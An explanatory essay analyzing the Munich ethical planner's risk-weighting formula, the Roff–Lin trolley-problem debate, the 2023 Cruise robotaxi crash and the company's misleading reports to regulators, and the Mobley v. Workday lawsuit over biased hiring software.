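The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each term. The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks M, which would otherwise be far larger than the other terms because it leaves out probability. The third term is based on an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted institutions to give priority to the people who are worst off.

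Responsibility, rᵢ, runs from 0 to just under 1. To assign it, the program works out every position that a road user could physically reach while obeying traffic law. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user has presumably broken a rule, and the program gives that person's risk less weight. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small share of responsibility because their vehicles are heavy and dangerous. One aim of assigning responsibility is to discourage pedestrians from relying on driverless cars to stop when they step in front of them.

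The preprint appears to contain two errors here. It repeats T where S should be, which would cancel out total risk, and it doesn't divide S by n as it does T. With ten road users, a responsibility of 0.2 would then make endangering someone count as an advantage. Geisslinger and colleagues wrote that they meant to prevent this, so they presumably intended to divide S by n.

### Two paths past a cyclist

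Suppose a car with one passenger has two ways past a cyclist. Nobody has broken a rule, so S is 0.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0 | 0.012 |
| T, average risk | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| E, difference in risk | 0.020 | 0 |
| Highest risk to anyone | 0.020 | 0.012 |

Path A has the lower total risk, but puts all of it on the cyclist. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person would choose path B, where nobody's risk exceeds 0.012. A cap of 0.015 on each person's risk would also rule out path A.

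The planner's own worst-off term does not necessarily favor path B, because it compares harm, not risk. If hitting the cyclist would be equally bad on both paths, M is the same for both, and only the equality term favors path B. With w₁ and w₂ both set to 1, the total apart from M is 0.030 for path A and 0.012 for path B, so the car takes path B. It would take path A only if total risk had more than ten times the weight of equality.

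Suppose path B is blocked, and the alternative to path A is a path C with a risk of 0.020 for both people. Path C is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist, but the program chooses it because its cost is 0.020, compared with 0.030 for path A. Equality can improve when one person loses and nobody gains, a problem philosophers call the leveling-down objection. The planner could avoid it by first discarding any path that is worse than another for someone and better for no one, a rule close to the Pareto principle in HERA.

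Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence, because the exponent γ also matters. In the example of paths A and B, suppose a collision with the cyclist would do harm of 0.45 on path A and 0.50 on path B, with the risks unchanged and all the weights equal. If γ is 1, the cost function gives 0.480 for path A and 0.512 for path B, so the car takes path A. If γ is 5, the values are about 0.048 and 0.043, so it takes path B.

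### Tests and successors

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations designed by hand. The researchers ran the same scenarios with a "selfish" planner, which minimized only its own car's risk, and a "standard" planner, which ignored risk. The ethical planner used equal weights.

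The researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner produced lower risks than the standard planner for every group. Compared with the selfish planner, it left the risk to the car's occupants about the same but greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants.

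The planner was minimizing the same calculated risks that the researchers then measured, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Simulated accidents are a more independent check, and in those the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of accidents and partly to errors in the risk model. They did not report a comparison with a planner that minimized only total risk, so it is unclear whether the equality and worst-off terms helped anyone.

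The responsibility term was switched off because the simulated road users followed fixed routes and did not react to the car. Real drivers brake and swerve, and real pedestrians might change their habits once they knew how the cars behaved.

A newer planner, proposed in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), can switch between the perspectives of all road users when it assesses risk. The paper notes that planners commonly define risk as possible harm to the automated vehicle itself. It also warns that ethics is harder to optimize than speed or safety because it is hard to define objectively or measure. The example of path C supports this point.

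Neither planner seems to have driven on public roads. Franziska Poszler, who helped design the Munich planner, joked in the acknowledgments of her doctoral thesis that she and Geisslinger "didn't manage to circle the Arc de Triumph with a self-driving vehicle."

### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues did not specify what the weights should be. They thought all road users should agree on them, and planned surveys to find out what people want. They also suggested that the settings might vary between countries or even individuals.

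Letting each person choose a car's ethical settings would be hard to defend, because that person rides inside the car while the cyclist who bears the risk has no say. A country could set one range for everyone, as it does with speed limits, but German law gives manufacturers only outer limits. It would forbid weighting risk by age, but it doesn't specify how much equality should count against total risk.

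For now, the decision falls largely to companies. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, wrote that companies need to program such decisions in advance, but that the field has not yet worked out how to turn broad values into working software. The Ethics Commission wanted manufacturers to make the programming guidance as transparent as possible and an independent body to review it. Publishing the weights would be a start, though most people would find the path C example easier to judge than a list of numbers.

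### Whether personal traits return through the harm estimate

The Munich planner does not use age or sex, but its harm formula uses mass, and children weigh less than adults. In the collision described above, a 30 kg child's speed would change by 49 km/h, compared with 47 km/h for the adult cyclist. The difference is small because the car is much heavier than either, and it disappears if the program assigns every pedestrian the same weight.

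Mass matters more in collisions between cars. If a 1,000 kg car and a 2,500 kg car collide head-on, the lighter car's speed changes two and a half times as much as the heavier car's, so the planner will tend to give the lighter car more room. People with less money may be more likely to drive small cars, so the formula could indirectly favor them, but it would do so because they are in more danger.

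An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to be seriously injured in the same collision. A formula that leaves out age therefore underestimates the older person's risk, and the car gives her less room than it would if age were included. Including age would protect old people more, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors preferred to spare the young. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing by age in unavoidable accidents, whichever group benefits, but it less clearly prohibits a car from passing a frail pedestrian more slowly on an ordinary street.

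More accurate harm estimates can also put cautious people at greater risk. If the program could recognize helmets, it would estimate less harm to a cyclist wearing one and might steer closer to her than to a cyclist without one.

Personal traits can also influence the car's decisions through the collision probability. A neural network that has seen few wheelchair users may predict their movements badly. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledged that any bias in the risk model automatically affects the car's ethical decisions. An inspector would therefore need to check the formula for forbidden words such as "age" and also compare how much room the car gives to different people.

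### Roff's argument that cars do not face dilemmas

In *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018), Heather Roff argued that the trolley problem distracts people from how self-driving cars work. She expected most of them to use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information. The car cannot know the true state of the world, because its sensors have a limited range and other vehicles block the view. It keeps a belief instead, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A policy tells it what to do for each belief, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total of rewards:

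Expected total = E[r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a parked van hides part of the sidewalk, and the car estimates a 2% chance that a child is behind it. Once it brakes, the car needs about 14 meters to stop from 50 km/h and about 5 meters from 30 km/h. Slowing down adds a few seconds to the trip. If the penalty for hitting a child is large enough, the best policy is to slow down before anyone appears, and the car may never have to choose between hitting the child and hitting an oncoming cyclist.

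Roff concluded that a trolley case involves one decision with certain results, while a car makes many decisions with uncertain results. She also argued that a car that learns from experience would need hundreds or thousands of practice trolley cases, and that someone would have to tell it which answers were right, although philosophers have not agreed on the answers. Like LaCroix, she did not think that surveys could supply them, and she added that people's choices under risk are often inconsistent.

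Roff was replying in part to the philosopher Patrick Lin, who defended trolley cases as a way to isolate questions such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. He also argued that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get the answer right. Roff accepted that the cases can test intuitions, but thought the important choices concern the objectives engineers give the car and wider effects, such as who can afford the service and how cities change to suit it.

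Roff is right about the engineering, and the Ethics Commission's rule 5 supports her emphasis on prevention. Her point about training applies less well to the Munich planner, which can score new situations with an explicit cost formula. It doesn't need training on a thousand trolley cases, but someone still has to choose the values of w₁, w₂ and w₃.

That choice also raises Lin's questions. A car that passes cyclists every day has to divide small risks between them and its passengers, and the question of whether numbers matter becomes how much weight to give total risk. Suppose one path gives five pedestrians a 0.01 risk of death each, and another gives a sixth pedestrian a risk of 0.02. Nobody is certain to die on either path, but the total risk is 0.05 on the first and 0.02 on the second. Roff wanted people to examine the objectives that engineers choose, so she and Lin may disagree less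 about what needs deciding than about whether a runaway trolley is a good way to explain it.

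## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco

The Munich planner divides risk among road users before a collision, but a car also has to respond after one. On the night of October 2, 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove about another 20 feet with her underneath. It belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM).

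Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed Quinn Emanuel's report with a state regulator and included Exponent's as an appendix. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

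### The crash

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk and soon crosses the Cruise car's lane. The car is moving at about 5.5 mph and keeps accelerating. |
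| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car is moving at 18.4 mph. |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
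| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with a tire on her leg. |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

The Cruise car sped up while the pedestrian was in its lane because its software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to a surprise. Koopman pointed out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan and the pedestrian collided, the software also predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

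If the car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have hit her. Cruise said in a blog post that the car responded within 460 milliseconds, faster than most human drivers. That may be true, but Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

### Why the car pulled over

Cruise designed its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, defines this as "a low-risk operating condition" that a car resorts to when its automated driving system fails or a human driver does not take over when asked. Depending on the situation, Cruise's cars could stop immediately, pull out of the lane, or clear an intersection before stopping. Koopman noted that, despite the name, the condition only has to be a stable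 stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and nobody has to show that it is the safest option available.

Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or delay an ambulance. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) had complained to federal regulators about Cruise cars that failed in travel lanes, some of which staff had to retrieve. Koopman suspected that such criticism had encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly.

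According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car pulled over because its software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The software classified the crash as a side impact, although she had gone under the front. The car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them.

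The car stopped when it did because the pedestrian's body held it back and made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet while it looked for a place to park.

The software was also inconsistent about risk. Just before the impact, it had lost track of the woman and detected only an unidentified object, but it braked hard because the object might be a person. When it started the car moving again, it no longer accounted for that possibility. Suppose that, on a scale where a death counts as 1, blocking the lane for 30 seconds has an expected harm of 0.0001 and dragging someone adds 0.5. Moving immediately is then better only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 5,000. After a collision with something that might be a person, the chance is surely much higher.

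Cruise's remote operators in Arizona could have checked where the pedestrian was, but the car waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping before it began to pull over. The operators connected within five seconds of the impact and saw and heard the collision on a slightly delayed video, when the car was already moving. Koopman recommended waiting briefly for remote help, and not moving at all until the position of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. Cruise's default of pulling over, like BHP's rule that brakes should release after an hour, suited the situations its designers had in mind.

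### Uber's one-second delay

Koopman also thought that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had a safety driver when it killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman crossing the road with a bicycle, on March 18, 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official report on that crash. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman*, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system "waffled in classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, or other." The system identified the danger only about a second before impact.

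The car could still have braked to reduce the severity of the collision. But Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression", which delayed any planned braking for one second while the system alerted the safety driver. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the engineers wanted to avoid extreme maneuvers in response to false alarms. The driver began braking only after the car had hit Herzberg.

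One second matters a great deal at that stage. A car traveling at 40 mph that brakes at 7 m/s² for one second slows to about 24 mph and has just over a third of its original kinetic energy.

The delay worked like a higher threshold, reducing false positives but increasing false negatives. Uber had a reason to want fewer false positives, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. But the delay was safe only if the operator was watching the road. The NTSB wrote in its preliminary report, which KQED covered, that Uber's system "relies on an attentive operator". Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the team running the tests had no formal safety plan, according to Streetsblog SF (2019). The operator had spent about a third of the drive on the phone.

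Engineers at Uber and Cruise each designed for a frequent nuisance in a way that made a rare emergency worse. Uber's car waited when it should have braked, because it was designed to limit false alarms. Cruise's car was designed to avoid blocking streets, so it moved when it should have stayed where it was.

### What people expect after a collision

More than two years before the San Francisco crash, Krügel and Uhl, with Bryn Balcombe, surveyed Americans about what a driverless car should do after hitting someone. In their example, an empty car could stay in its lane, with a 0.2% risk of killing five road workers, or change lanes, with a 1% risk of killing one. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 either way.

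With no further information, 61% wanted the car to change lanes. When the researchers added that the car could detect a collision with the five workers but not with the one, and so would drive away after killing him, 48% did. When it could detect only a collision with the one worker, 72% did. The victims died whether or not the car detected the collision, so respondents evidently thought it mattered in itself that the car stop, call the police and record the crash.

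Most respondents wanted cars to have this ability and assumed that they already did, though regulations did not require it. They also said they would pay for it, but people may be less willing to pay than they say in a survey. The researchers analyzed only the 612 of 1,138 people who correctly answered a difficult question about the scenario, so the figures describe unusually careful readers.

The San Francisco crash gives a stronger reason to want such technology, because the car's behavior after the collision made the pedestrian's injuries worse. But detecting a collision was not enough, since Cruise's car did detect one and responded by pulling over, dragging the pedestrian.

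### What Cruise told regulators

A bystander called 911. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted emergency services. At 3:45 a.m., using the remote center's data, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met regulators later that day.

At most of those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then waited for questions without mentioning the dragging themselves. Quinn Emanuel concluded that poor internet connections had probably kept officials at three meetings from seeing the video properly. The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video, and Cruise discussed the dragging with them.

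Accounts also conflict about whether Cruise offered to show the video to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. Cruise employees said the commission had declined an offer to see it. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023), the commission's lead analyst for driverless cars, swore that Cruise's representative had made no such offer. She said that when they spoke by phone, he told her only that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance.

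Cruise gave reporters a similar story. Well into the afternoon, it was still telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although senior communications staff knew by then that it had moved again. The written reports it submitted one day and ten days after the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

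In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported that it had found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, among other things. But the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it had not interviewed the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. Later that year Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This makes the firm's conclusion hard to rely on, though companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial.

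The authorities imposed several penalties:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023.
- The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required regular reports on miles driven, software updates and traffic violations.
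- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office explained that it can still prosecute if Cruise breaks the terms of a three-year agreement.

All three fines were for Cruise's reporting rather than its car's driving. They total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist (2024). Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM shut down the robotaxi operation.

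### Whether the overall injury rate matters more

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against this because of the cars' overall safety record. Cruise later wrote that its cars had driven over 5 million miles and were safer than a human benchmark in dense cities.

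A human driver started the crash and fled, and Cruise's simulations indicated that one of its cars in the Nissan's place would have avoided the woman. If driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, banning them because of one horrifying crash could lead to more injuries. Despite his criticism, Koopman agreed that a major accident should not by itself end the development of driverless cars.

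But Cruise had little data to support the argument. The woman was the first pedestrian injured in a crash involving one of its cars in those 5 million miles. One such injury in that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Such comparisons set the cars' crashes per mile against an estimate for people driving in similar conditions.

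Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which drivers count as comparable, since city streets have more crashes per mile than freeways. Police records also miss some minor injuries. But the estimate for human drivers would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than people, which seems unlikely. The figures are less informative about deaths because fatal crashes are rare. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

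California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11, 2026. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called the freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective steps, but these had not solved the problem. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt, but paused freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix and Miami.

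The 82% figure does not show that the DMV was wrong. An injury rate leaves out near misses, such as a car driving through a work zone without hitting anyone. An average over all roads can also hide a danger to one group, here road workers. The DMV's order was narrow enough to take account of both kinds of evidence. Waymo could keep driving on city streets, and can return to California's freeways once it shows it has fixed the problem.

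Cruise could have made a similar distinction. The cars' overall safety record, which Vogt relied on, was relevant to whether they should be on the road at all, but his engineers were asking about a pause to fix a known fault. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence of how others drive. Cruise eventually recalled 950 vehicles. Another such crash was unlikely in the time a short pause would have taken, but the pause would also have had few drawbacks.

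Injury rates also depend on honest reports of individual crashes. After NHTSA found that Cruise had left out the dragging, the company added details to its reports on four other crashes. A regulator that counts injuries from incomplete reports may conclude that a fleet is safer than it is.

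## The lawsuit over Workday's applicant screening

Investigators could reconstruct the Cruise crash from video and sensor data, but a rejected job applicant usually has only a short email and can't tell from it whether a person read the application or software marked it down. Derek Mobley collected more than 100 rejections from companies that take applications through Workday, a California software firm. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability. The court has not yet decided whether it does, but its rulings have changed whom applicants can sue when software screens them.

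### How software screens an application

Screening software first parses the application, turning a résumé into separate items such as jobs, dates, degrees and skills. An employer can then apply explicit rules to these items. In a 2025 court brief, Workday gave the example of a customer that automatically rejects everyone unwilling to relocate.

The software may also score applications. Workday's Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then rates the match as strong, good, fair or low, or marks it "pending" or "unable to score", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). An applicant isn't rejected by the rating itself. But if a recruiter with 1,000 applications reads only the strong matches, everyone rated lower is screened out, and an applicant whose résumé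 the software could not score may do no better than one it rated low.

Some software learns what to look for from a company's past hiring. Suppose 800 men and 200 women, all equally qualified, applied to a company, and its recruiters hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. Forty of the women mentioned a women's club on their résumés, and the recruiters hired them at the same rate as the other women.

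| | Applied | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's club on résumé | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| No women's club on résumé | 960 | 176 | 18% |

A program trained to predict whom the recruiters hired will tend to lower the score of any résumé that mentions a women's club, although the club has nothing to do with the work. Deleting every applicant's sex from the data doesn't prevent this, because the club still indicates the applicant's sex. If the developers delete the clubs too, the program can use other details that differ between men's and women's résumés.

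Amazon had this problem with an experimental recruiting tool that gave applicants one to five stars. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the company had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to those terms but could not be sure it would not penalize others, and Amazon abandoned the project. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

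Other stand-ins are easy to find on an ordinary résumé. Mobley's shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. A graduation year usually reveals someone's age to within a few years. A gap between jobs is a much less reliable stand-in for disability, since people may also have been raising children or unable to find work.

### An age limit written into the software

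iTutorGroup hired online English tutors for students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that in 2020 the company explicitly programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software turned away more than 200 qualified Americans. One of them applied again with a more recent birth date and was offered an interview. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

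This was a case of disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate treatment requires proof of intent, and an age limit in the software is about as clear as such proof gets. Amazon's tool is an example of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

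To bring a disparate-impact claim, applicants must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. If the disparity is by race or sex, the employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. For a disparity by age, the employer only has to show that the practice is based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier.

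The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. One applicant can expose an age limit by changing only the birth date on an application, much as researchers test for bias by changing only the name on a résumé. To show a disparate impact, applicants generally need the results for thousands of people, which the companies have.

### The 2024 ruling on vendors

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. One job he applied for had almost the same requirements as the contract work he was doing at Hewlett Packard. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. Some employers required personality tests, which he said were likely to screen out people with depression.

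The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not contain enough facts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He filed a more detailed version, and that July Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, for reasons she gave in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

Workday argued that the federal discrimination laws did not cover it, because it only sells software. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, since such agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the laws also cover an employer's "agent". She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it work they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses software or people.

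She did not extend this to every program an employer uses. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not responsible, because the employer alone chose to reject them, as iTutorGroup allegedly did. Mobley says Workday's software takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

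Lin also gave an example of what could happen if vendors were exempt. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. Nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers did not intend to discriminate. This is a good argument for holding vendors responsible, but it fits Mobley's surviving claims less well. Disparate impact does not require intent, so applicants could sue the employers anyway. Vendor liability helps Mobley mainly in a practical way, because he can sue the one company able to change the software instead of more than a hundred employers.

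Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. Mobley argued that the company knew of its tools' effects, but the law requires more than knowledge to show intentional discrimination.

At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish that Workday's software had rejected Mobley or anyone else. Lin found this claim plausible, partly because of the number and timing of the rejections and research on biased algorithms. The complaint also cited Amazon's tool.

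The number of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it may seem. If each application has a 2% chance of leading to an interview, an applicant has a 13% chance of getting no interviews from 100 applications, even without discrimination. If the chance of an interview is 5%, that falls to 0.6%. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that a computer sent the email, but the computer may have been following a rule like the one about relocation.

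### The nationwide age claim

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which others can join by opting in. It covered people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and had been "denied employment recommendations". Four other applicants over 40 had described sending hundreds of applications and getting almost no interviews.

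Workday objected that these people had different qualifications and had applied for different jobs at companies that used the software differently. Lin replied that they shared one central question, whether Workday's AI system puts applicants over 40 at a disadvantage. If it does, all of them had to compete on unequal terms, including any who would not have been hired anyway.

This was a smaller victory than some headlines suggested. Mobley had met a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The only immediate consequence was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. Lin said that Workday could ask her to break up the collective once both sides had gathered more evidence. In July 2025 she expanded the collective to include people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, AI software from a company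 that Workday had acquired.

The possible size of the group attracted attention. Workday told the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software during the period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure counts applications, not people, and does not show how many rejections involved AI. It presumably includes applications that recruiters read carefully and then rejected in Workday.

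### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing called Workday's arguments "sketchy". That seems too harsh, because two federal appeals courts, covering other parts of the country, have held that applicants cannot bring such claims. Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could therefore still throw out the age claim after years of work on it.

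In the same March ruling, Lin dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer. The complaint didn't explain how software could detect either condition, and Bussing thought that even AI couldn't yet do it. The plaintiff's lawyers then amended the claim to allege that the software can pick up signs of illness in a work history, such as medical leave or a pattern that suggests treatment and recovery. On June 22 Lin let the amended claim proceed. This is possible in principle, since a program that has learned to mark down gaps can do so without any information about their cause, but nobody has yet shown that Workday's software does it.

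The June ruling was mainly about California law. Workday argued that California's discrimination law should not apply to plaintiffs who live in other states. Lin disagreed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs. Lin also removed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a claim about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. She did not consider whether those claims were true.

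In May another judge, Laurel Beeler, made the case harder to prove by ruling that Workday did not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she considered the data confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. Protecting such tests makes some sense, since companies might run fewer of them if the results could be used against them in court. But Workday also cites its testing as a reason to trust its products, and applicants have no way to check.

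By September the plaintiffs had asked to turn the lawsuit into a class action, which would include everyone in the affected groups unless they opted out. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

### Workday's defense

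Workday mainly argues that employers make the decisions. It compares its recruiting software to Microsoft Word, a standard product that customers use as they like. It says customers can switch the AI features on or off, ignore the grades and read every application themselves, and that any automatic rejection follows a rule the customer chose and does not involve AI. Workday also says it cannot see its customers' job postings or applications, does not write or grade the personality tests, and encourages customers to leave decisions to people.

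Workday also denies that its tools are biased. "Our technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits," it said in a statement quoted by Sellers (2026), *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

The November filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes, add more specific points:

- Two different companies built the three AI features in dispute and trained them on different data. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, and each one configures it for itself.
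- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that an AI feature ever scored or ranked them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.
- The plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from almost 500 that had not.

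The comparison with Word is the weakest part of this defense. Word does not grade applicants, and Workday's own website advertised software that could move candidates forward or dispose of them automatically. An employer who is free to ignore a grade may still rely on it, since people tend to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Lin's theory of liability requires only that the software take part in the decision, so Workday could lose even if no program rejected anyone by itself.

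The statement about qualifications does not address the complaint about stand-ins either, because Mobley's college degree is a qualification that also reveals his race and sex. The risk of bias depends heavily on how Workday trained the software. A tool that only compares the skills in a posting with those on a résumé is less likely to copy past recruiters' preferences than Amazon's was, though it could still disadvantage older applicants who describe the same skills in older terms. The plaintiffs allege that at least one tool was trained on companies' existing employees. Workday says the component they mean only connects customers to other firms' products.

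Workday has a stronger argument about the evidence. Lin's 2024 ruling treated Workday's platform as the common factor in Mobley's rejections. If fewer than one in five of the employers in the plaintiffs' accounts had turned on a disputed feature, most of the rejections they describe have some other explanation. Employers with the features on and employers with them off both sent rejections, but this is weaker evidence because people joined the case after being rejected and would report rejections from either group. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants were rejected in each group. The plaintiffs cannot yet run that test because the data doesn't include ages.

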